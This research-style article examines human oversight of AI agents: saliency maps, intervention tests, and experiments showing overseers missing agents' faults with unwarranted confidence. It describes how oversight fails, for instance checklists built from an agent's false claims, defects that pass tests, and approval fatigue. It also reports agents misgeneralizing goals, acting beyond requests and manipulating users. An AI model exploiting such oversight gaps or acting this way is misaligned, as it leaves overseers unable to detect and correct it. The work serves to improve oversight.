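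The same kind of test works on language models, often with just a new prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten example dialogues, each about a sum with two unknown values. In each one, the model asked the user for both values and then gave the answer. When the researchers gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering correctly. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first. The ten examples couldn't have revealed this, because asking was always correct in them.

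### Testing a value function directly

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applied intervention tests to a value function on a much larger scale. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, each rewarded only the first time. The researchers changed one or two things in a scene, predicted which version should have the highest value, and counted how often the value function rated that version highest.

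A diamond is useful only to a player with an iron pickaxe. The critic valued the scene with both the diamond and the pickaxe above the scenes with only one or neither in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ordering. It also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. These tests can detect a combination that a saliency map might miss, since a patch on the diamond would show that it mattered in one frame but not that its value depended on the pickaxe.

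Another result from the same study shows that an accurate sign can mislead. The agent has no memory, so the critic uses the items the agent is carrying to judge how far the game has progressed. More items mean fewer rewards are left to earn. Replacing early-game items with late-game items lowered the critic's estimate in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of the pairs tested. A signed map could therefore show a stone pickaxe as "bad news", even though the agent can't mine iron without one. An overseer who took this to mean that the agent avoids pickaxes would be wrong.

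The critic was also a poor guide to how well the agent played. Although it nearly always recognized when a diamond was within reach of an agent with the right tool, the agent collected one in only 35.0% of 10,000 games. It ended 69.0% of the games by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues think the agent does this on purpose when it has little left to gain, because dying in lava carries no penalty while starving loses points. As evidence, they report that the critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84% of these deaths, and that an agent trained with a penalty for dying no longer behaved this way. But the penalty would also have taught an agent that walked into lava by accident to avoid it. A better test would be to refill the agent's food, water and energy at the edge of the lava and see whether it still walked in.

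### How far a single case can be trusted

The moved coin is a counterexample showing that "the coin is good news" doesn't imply "the agent is after the coin", but it doesn't show how often such inferences fail. The CoinRun developers chose striking frames, and Atrey and colleagues chose behaviors that were unusual or already well known, so neither sample can give an error rate for ordinary audits.

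A single run of an agent can also be misleading. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter Minecraft agent that chooses its actions partly at random. When they placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, it went for the tree the first time and the ore the second. In another test, it did something odd on the first try that took more than 500 further attempts to reproduce. Most worryingly, when they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, the agent punched the villager to death in about 30% of runs, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. An auditor who ran this scene once would have had about a 70% chance of missing the problem, but ten runs would have reduced that chance to under 3%.

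An agent may not have a single goal that it pursues in every situation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. In about 5,000 mazes with the cheese placed elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese 71.4% of the time when it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances in the maze, and the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close. Someone who watched only a few mazes could therefore conclude that the agent's goal was the cheese or that it was the corner.

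Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese. By changing just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. But moving the real cheese worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Like the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun, these edits acted on a real mechanism that accounted for only part of the agent's behavior.

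Retraining an agent can also change the result. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that agents prefer color to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and traced the preference to the color channel the agent happened to use to detect its target. Changing only the random seed altered some preferences. An audit of one agent therefore may not apply to another trained the same way.

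What agents learn is still partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one or two kinds of colored shape, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. A simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which one it would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after a second stage that rewarded something else. An agent's training history, which a saliency map doesn't contain, may therefore give an overseer useful suspicions to test.

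*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied Grad-CAM and another attribution method to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but trained them on only 10 levels for a million steps each. The original developers found that a network trained on 100 levels seemed to memorize them and had far fewer features they could interpret. Maps of the newer agents may therefore show little about how an agent plays levels it hasn't seen.

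*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the moved coin to define what it means for an agent to intend something. If the coin is moved directly in front of the agent and it still runs to the end of the level, getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places changes course, so it passes the test. The definition depends on what the agent would do in a different situation, which a saliency map of the current frame can't show.

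Armstrong and colleagues gave the overseer a simpler task than interpreting attributions. Their algorithm used levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, to produce two candidate goals, in effect getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It could show a person one typical image of success for each goal and ask which goal was correct. After further training on the right answer, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone got it in 65.42%. The researchers assumed the person would choose correctly and didn't test how reliably people do.

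## How confidence compares with accuracy in oversight

An overseer who misreads a display may still move the coin, replay the scene or ask a colleague if they have doubts, but probably won't if they feel sure. In experiments, participants often felt they understood a model they couldn't predict, and one improved review tool made people surer of their wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. None of these experiments used a signed saliency display of an agent, though three used signed attributions for other kinds of model.

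### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose an overseer judges $n$ clips of an agent. After each judgment $i$, the overseer states the probability $c_i$ that it is right, from 0 to 1. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of judgments that are right:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i.$$

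People with saliency maps were right 22.5% of the time in the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues. If their average confidence had been 60%, they would have been overconfident by 37.5 percentage points.

This average doesn't show whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Imagine three overseers who each judge ten clips and get six right:

| Overseer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | Difference between right and wrong | Brier score |
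|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0 points | 0.33 |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 18 points | 30 points | 0.15 |
| Cara | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.24 |

Cara is not overconfident, but her answers don't show a supervisor which four judgments to recheck. Ben is overconfident, but a supervisor who rechecked everything he rated below 70% would find all his mistakes. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between $c_i$ and $y_i$, reflects both overconfidence and how well confidence separates correct judgments from mistakes. Ben has the best (lowest) score.

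In most of the studies below, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7 instead of giving a probability. A rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean 71% sure, so subtracting the share of right answers from it would be meaningless. Ratings can still show whether people were more confident when they were right, and whether a new display changed confidence without changing accuracy.

Confidence in a judgment is also different from trust in the system. An overseer who is 95% sure that an agent is broken has high confidence and low trust. Reliance differs from both because it concerns what people do with the system's output. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. One of their participants noticed that an agent wasn't using the official website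 and thought this defeated the purpose, but still relied on the agent by accepting its result.

Studies don't always distinguish trust or confidence from reliance. Lai and Tan, for example, reported "trust" in their hotel-review experiment, but they measured reliance. The clinicians whom biased models misled relied on bad advice, but their lower accuracy doesn't show how confident they felt.

### Data scientists and attribution charts

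Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise, mostly by altering the data. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

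On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant read the direction of an effect correctly but still missed the fault. This person saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence on income, wasn't sure why, and decided that it "makes sense".

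Those two averages don't measure overconfidence, because someone can understand a chart and still miss a problem in the data behind it. Participants were also appropriately less confident on the question that asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people. It was the only question with an average rating below 5, and 8 of the 11 participants recognized that 20 cases weren't enough. Trust, which the researchers measured with a separate questionnaire, hardly changed (3.70 before people used the tools and 3.90 afterward).

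In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues tested nonsensical explanations by rearranging the feature names on the charts shown to about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the underlying model, as they should. But few of them voiced suspicion, and they considered the model about as ready for use as people with the real charts did. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale.

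In the survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more of the four reading questions correctly (a correlation of 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation). But reading a chart was much easier than knowing what it meant. When asked what the scores on a chart of a single prediction represented, only 5.6% of participants described them accurately, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all.

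### The illusion of understanding

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a tide works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One proposed cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. An overseer who can point to the coin and the buzzsaw on a saliency map might make the same mistake about an agent.

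In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion using a signed display. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red cells marked details that raised the estimate, blue cells marked details that lowered it, and stronger colors marked larger effects. Pointing at a cell showed the size of its effect as a number. In one row, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

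Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. They explored the table, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict. Then they saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | Not asked | 4.33 |
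| After exploring the red and blue table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, when guessing would give 1.86. They had therefore learned something from the red and blue cells or from the predictions, but not nearly enough to predict the model reliably. Answering the questions didn't make people doubt themselves. Online, their confidence fell sharply only when they learned how many they had got wrong.

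The online group had rated its understanding at 4.33 before it saw any attributions, and the colors raised that rating by only 0.42. Much of the misplaced confidence may therefore not have come from the display. The final drop is also hard to interpret, because almost anyone who does badly on a test will lower their rating of their own understanding. A comparison group that took the same test without ever seeing the colors would have shown how much the colors contributed.

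The ratings may also have been less inflated than they look. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others. Someone could understand that and still fail to place a loan's risk in the right 20-point band, as most of the questions required.

Six participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments show how signed cells can mislead. All six noticed that features affected one another, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that an effect must keep going in one direction, so that if having no dependents pushed the risk one way, having two would push it further. They called the model illogical when the colors didn't fit this assumption. Participants also formed rules of thumb, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", from a few striking cases and overlooked other contributing features.

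### Highlights that people found helpful

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, compared a signed text display with no display. Their 271 participants read a short summary and decided which of three news articles it described. Everyone saw a language model's score for each article's similarity to the summary. Some also saw SHAP highlights, with words that raised the score in cyan and words that lowered it in pink. Others saw sentences picked out by an automatic summarizer, or one of two kinds of highlights that the researchers designed for this task.

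Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, with three articles on the same topic that differed only in small details. These are the results on the hard questions for four of the five groups:

| Help, in addition to the similarity scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Signed SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Sentences picked by the summarizer | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

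The signed highlights lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points (p = 0.002). People who used them did barely better than the 33.3% they would have scored by guessing or by always choosing the article with the highest similarity score. They also answered faster than people without highlights. In one published example, SHAP did not emphasize the only detail that distinguished the correct article, a rise in river levels after a volcanic eruption. The highlights explained a similarity score that was useless on these questions, so even a perfect explanation of it might not have helped.

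Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights had helped, so their answers couldn't have distinguished the best display from the worst. Asking which information had been most useful worked slightly better. The SHAP group showed no clear preference for the highlights, while the groups with task-specific highlights did. But most people shown the summarizer's sentences also chose the highlights, even though those had lowered their accuracy too.

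The experiment didn't measure confidence in each answer, and people can find a display helpful without being sure of their answers. It also had no group with unsigned SHAP highlights, so the loss may have had little to do with the sign. SHAP users complained more than the other groups about having too many highlights, which could be a problem in any display that colors almost every word.

### Reviewing a web agent's work

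The newest studies concern language-model agents that browse the web or write code. They tested action traces (records of an agent's steps and stated reasons) and tools for reviewing the agent's work, not signed saliency displays. They can therefore show how people's confidence changes when an agent's behavior becomes easier to follow, but not how much confidence a pair of "good news" and "bad news" panels would add.

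In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported an experiment with Magentic-UI, an agent that answers questions by visiting websites. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each reviewed eight of the agent's finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, participants had the ordinary trace of text and screenshots. For the other four, they had a new interface that added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

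People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60. The published averages also make it possible to work out how many judgments of each kind people made:

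| Agent's answer and person's judgment | Judgments, old | Judgments, new | Confidence, old | Confidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 | 13 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 11 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Correct answer, accepted | 22 | 24 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Correct answer, rejected | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | – |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

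The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people were about 1.2 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with the new one they were about 0.3 points less confident when they were right. A manager told "correct, and I'm fairly sure" could have taken some reassurance from that under the old interface. Under the new one, people who accepted an answer were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

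These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers was large (0.85 standard deviations), but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88. The intervals for the time saved and the overall rise in confidence both included zero. Confidence fell slightly when people accepted correct answers, so the new interface didn't raise confidence in every case.

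The row of green check marks is a likely reason for the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement as met. Participants saw a neat, faithful summary of what the agent reported doing, and some treated it as evidence that the agent had done it. An accurate saliency map of a mistaken value function could mislead people in much the same way.

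### Missing hidden defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested a larger group on programming in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026). Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the built-in checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

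Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but confidence stayed high throughout. In 34 of the 43 attempts where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

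Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, must therefore have shrunk. Their ability to tell which of their own solutions were wrong hardly improved. Some of the improvement in success may have come from practice.

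Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to find it. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 attempts they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognize what it meant. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. Testing a canceled charge would not have revealed the problem, though it would have felt just as thorough as testing a charge with an equal refund, which would have revealed it because the balance should have been zero.

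Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative than their confidence ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect (p = 0.014). Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a sign that people are somewhat aware of how carefully they are working. But participants rated their thoroughness after the task, so those who had just found a defect may have given themselves credit for it.

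More skilled programmers were more accurate but apparently not much more confident. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates could easily be different in a larger group.

### Why wrong answers can feel right

In interviews published in June 2026, developers who use software agents at work described the signs that reassure them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 of them, 12 from the same company, and identified four shortcuts that they used when reviewing an agent's finished work:

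- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they couldn't really judge the language. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched, although two agents can make the same mistake.

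The interviews didn't measure confidence or accuracy, so they can't show how often these shortcuts fail. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check in full. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

Every silent defect in the programming study passed the checks, and one participant said they had assumed the solution was correct for that reason. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a web agent's wrong answers often wrote that its process seemed reasonable. People using a flowchart of the agent's steps correctly judged only 39% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% for people using a list of requirements and assumptions. The two groups had different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

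A sensible plan and a passing test appear in many cases where the agent is right and many where it is wrong, so they raise confidence in both. A bright coin on a saliency map has the same weakness, because the brightness doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach the coin.

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, while overseers may do the job for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues from earlier research on automation that long use of AI agents weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. If skill declined while confidence stayed the same, overconfidence would grow, but the paper has no new measurements of either.

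### When people became more cautious

Several of the tools that Qu and colleagues tested on unintuitive words improved people's judgment without making them more confident. For the loan table, writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding from 4.60 to 3.95 when a moderator was present. It made little difference online, where people wrote for about 7 minutes, compared with 11 with a moderator.

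Seeing an agent fail can also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, people who had just dealt with an obvious defect fixed the silent defect in the next task 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it only 1 time out of 11. Only six people had that order of tasks, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

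Some displays make people cautious by showing what an agent failed to do. One participant in the web-agent studies preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent hadn't been able to find, while the other designs suggested unjustified confidence in the result. A "bad news" panel might have a similar effect because it shows evidence against a good outcome. It could equally make the display look so complete that the overseer stops looking for anything else. To find out which effect is more common, experimenters would have to ask people for a probability after each judgment about an agent, with and without the signs, and compare the probabilities for right and wrong judgments.

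## Design requirements for oversight interfaces

An interface can make overseers more confident without helping them catch more faults, so a designer has to do more than draw attributions accurately. The nine requirements below are for a designer who has already decided to show signed attributions. Nobody has tested them together, and most are inferred from arithmetic, perception research or experiments with other displays.

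| Requirement | Evidence that it helps overseers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the output on every map | Moderate: one direct experiment, on house prices | Someone must choose which output to explain |
| Show the baseline | Inference, strong: a new baseline can reverse a sign | Some baselines can't be drawn |
| Use one scale for both signs | Inference, strong: separate scales distort the comparison | Weak effects may disappear |
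| Don't rely on red and green | Inference, strong: many color-blind people can't tell them apart | Almost none |
| Show the total for each sign and the net effect | Inference, moderate | More numbers to read |
| Flag unstable signs and the unexplained remainder | Inference, moderate | Extra computation and too many warnings |
| Offer an intervention test beside the map | Strong in expert audits, untested with overseers | A safe copy of the agent's environment, and time |
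| Ask for a judgment before showing the display | Mixed: direct experiments, on other kinds of AI advice | Time and annoyance |
| Train people with feedback | Mixed: direct experiments, on other tasks | A supply of cases with known answers |

### Labels, scales and colors

The interface should label each map to show whether it explains the value estimate, the score for one action, or the difference between two actions. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people often rejected correct predictions when they had signed evidence but didn't know which price range it concerned. The right output to explain depends on the overseer's question. An overseer who asks "Why did it jump?" needs a map of the difference between jumping and some alternative, while one who asks "Does it expect to reach the coin?" needs a map of the value estimate. The software could compare the chosen action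 with the second-highest-scoring one by default, but overseers should be able to compare it with the action they think the agent should have taken.

Labels also helped in an experiment where AI models did the overseeing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against short customer reviews. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the models cited the missing name in about 60% of their false alarms. Adding the names eliminated this complaint and sharply reduced false alarms. People may react differently, but labeling a saliency map takes just as little effort.

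The wording of a label may matter too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. "Raised the estimated chance of success" may therefore be a safer label than "good news", which sounds like a verdict on the object. This is an extrapolation, since neither label tells the overseer what to do.

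A vision model's black baseline image is easy to show as a thumbnail. If the baseline is instead a row of zeros in a hidden layer, which is harder to show, the label can at least give the model's output at that baseline, such as "0.70 before any features". The two panels should also share a scale. If this makes weak effects invisible, a button could magnify both panels by the same amount and display the magnification.

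Blue and orange would distinguish positive from negative saliency for most people, and plus and minus signs would work even on a gray printout. These choices don't need an experiment to justify them. But if color shows the sign, it can't also show the type of object, as it did in the CoinRun interface, so the objects would need outlines or written names.

### Totals, unstable signs and the remainder

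A short readout under the panels could meet several requirements at once. Here is an invented one for a frame with a coin and a buzzsaw:

| Quantity | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Estimate for this frame | 0.78 |
| Estimate at the baseline | 0.70 |
| Raised by labeled objects | +0.12 |
| Lowered by labeled objects | −0.07 |
| Net effect of labeled objects | +0.05 |
| Not explained | +0.03 |

Showing only the net effect would hide the opposing effects of the coin and the saw. The last row matters because the estimate rose by 0.08, and the labeled objects account for only 0.05 of that. The other 0.03 might come from features that nobody has named, or from error in approximating the integral. This remainder is more than half the size of the net effect, so an overseer who saw it would have a reason not to explain the frame by the coin and the saw alone.

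The two totals depend on how finely the software divides the picture. If it adds up thousands of pixels separately, tiny positive and negative attributions can produce large totals that mean very little. Adding them up by object first avoids this but hides any conflict within an object, so the readout should show which level it uses. Object saliency scores need not add up, so a readout for that method should include a note explaining this instead of a remainder.

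The software could find unstable signs by repeating the calculation with ten reasonable baselines and reporting, for example, that the saw's attribution was negative in nine of them. That would take about ten times as much computation. Agreement among the baselines wouldn't prove the sign right, because all ten could share a flaw.

No experiment has tested how overseers respond to such flags, but short warnings can change people's decisions. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative tricks, such as flattery. They followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward when they saw no warnings, and 53.7% when a brief warning appeared at the moment of each trick, although they didn't report being more aware of manipulation with the warnings.

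Each group had only 30 people, and a warning about a trick is more pointed than a note about a baseline. If half the patches on every frame carried a flag, overseers would probably learn to ignore the flags. A designer could reduce the number of flags by marking only attributions large enough to affect the overseer's conclusion.

### An intervention test beside the map

When overseers suspect that an agent is pursuing the coin, the interface should let them move the coin and replay the scene. Audits such as the CoinRun one support this requirement, but they were carried out by researchers with plenty of time and skill. We don't know whether ordinary overseers would choose good tests and interpret the results correctly.

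The interface could make a good test easier to run. Before the replay, the overseer would write down a prediction, such as "if the coin moves to the left, the agent will go left". The software would then run the original scene and the changed scene many times each and show how often the agent went each way. Writing the prediction first makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterward.

Asking people to imagine a test is a poor substitute for running one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI model had written for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group considered how the result would change if a key step of the plan were different, a second identified the plan's assumptions, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

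People asked "what if" questions, which prompted them to imagine changes, accepted faulty work most often, significantly more than those prompted to look for assumptions (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from people without prompts. Users nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the paper's two analyses give conflicting results. People who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but theirs was the least accurate after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

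A real test needs a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. For the language-model agent that issued an unrequested refund, the software could delete the stored memory behind the refund and rerun the conversation with a dummy payment system. A reviewer with an afternoon has time for this, but someone who must approve the refund within ten seconds does not.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates these two jobs. In its framework, real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs, while systemic overseers watch for patterns over many tasks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. The framework also includes compliance overseers, who enforce legal and contractual duties. Intervention tests fit the systemic job best. The real-time interface could then show the results as a list of known faults, for instance "tends to run past the coin when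 it isn't by the end wall".

### Answering before the display appears

An overseer who sees the map first may simply adopt the conclusion it suggests. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent this. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

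Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The researchers call such hurdles cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think instead of accepting advice automatically. Here is how often people found the right ingredient:

| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
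| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI's advice behind a hurdle | 57% | 27% |

The hurdles reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI suggestions from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than they would have done without it, and the hurdles didn't significantly change accuracy over all questions. The three hurdles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

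People rated the designs with hurdles as more complex, and the benefits were uneven. Everyone got better at spotting the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly on the whole task, including the replacement (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the rest).

Asking people to put in more effort doesn't always help them more. In *AI Watchdog*, requiring people to write a response to each warning was not detectably better than showing the warning alone. The planted-error study by Ghosh and colleagues also found that no prompt was clearly better than having none. These results favor a quick question ("What is the agent trying to do, and how sure are you?") over a form.

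Even if answering early doesn't immediately improve people's judgments, an interface that records their answers before and after they see the display lets a supervisor count how often they then corrected a mistake and how often they abandoned a right answer. An overseer with hundreds of episodes to review could do this for a random sample.

### Training with feedback

Training overseers has inconsistent benefits, as does showing them confidence scores, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). In medicine, training people to avoid reasoning errors has also had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, one randomized trial found that such training helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in written cases about children. Another study found that it didn't reduce medical students' errors in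 computer-based cases.

None of this training concerned saliency displays. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to agent oversight, but part of the gain after feedback may have come from practice. The requirement for feedback therefore rests partly on the argument that overseers rarely find out that they misread an agent, so they have little chance to correct a bad habit without feedback.

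A trainer could provide the feedback by mixing episodes from sound agents with episodes from agents deliberately trained toward a wrong goal, asking for a judgment, and then revealing the answer. The episodes should include accurate maps that suggest a false conclusion, such as a map that highlights a coin in front of an agent that only runs to the right. Otherwise people may learn to assume that a sensible-looking map means a sound agent.

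Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Ghosh and colleagues instructed a language model to put a particular kind of error into each faulty plan, and they warn that the kind of error may have influenced how people behaved. Overseers trained on a few kinds of fault could get better at finding only those kinds, so some test cases should contain kinds that never appeared in training.

### What overseers want and what the law requires

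Overseers ask for more than better explanations. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades.

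When workshop participants designed their own interfaces, they wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. The workshops can't show that such an interface would make people more accurate, and people often like displays that don't help them. But the participants' frustration with checking everything suggests that they also need help deciding which episodes to review, which none of the nine requirements covers.

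Faas and colleagues also draw on earlier work that gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A saliency map can help only with the knowledge. Gaube and colleagues set a more practical standard, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer who correctly diagnoses a fault but can't stop the agent doesn't meet that standard.

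European law has some of the same concerns. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the human oversight rules of the EU AI Act as they stood on 27 July 2026. Designers of high-risk AI systems must include suitable interface tools so that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

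- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
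- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

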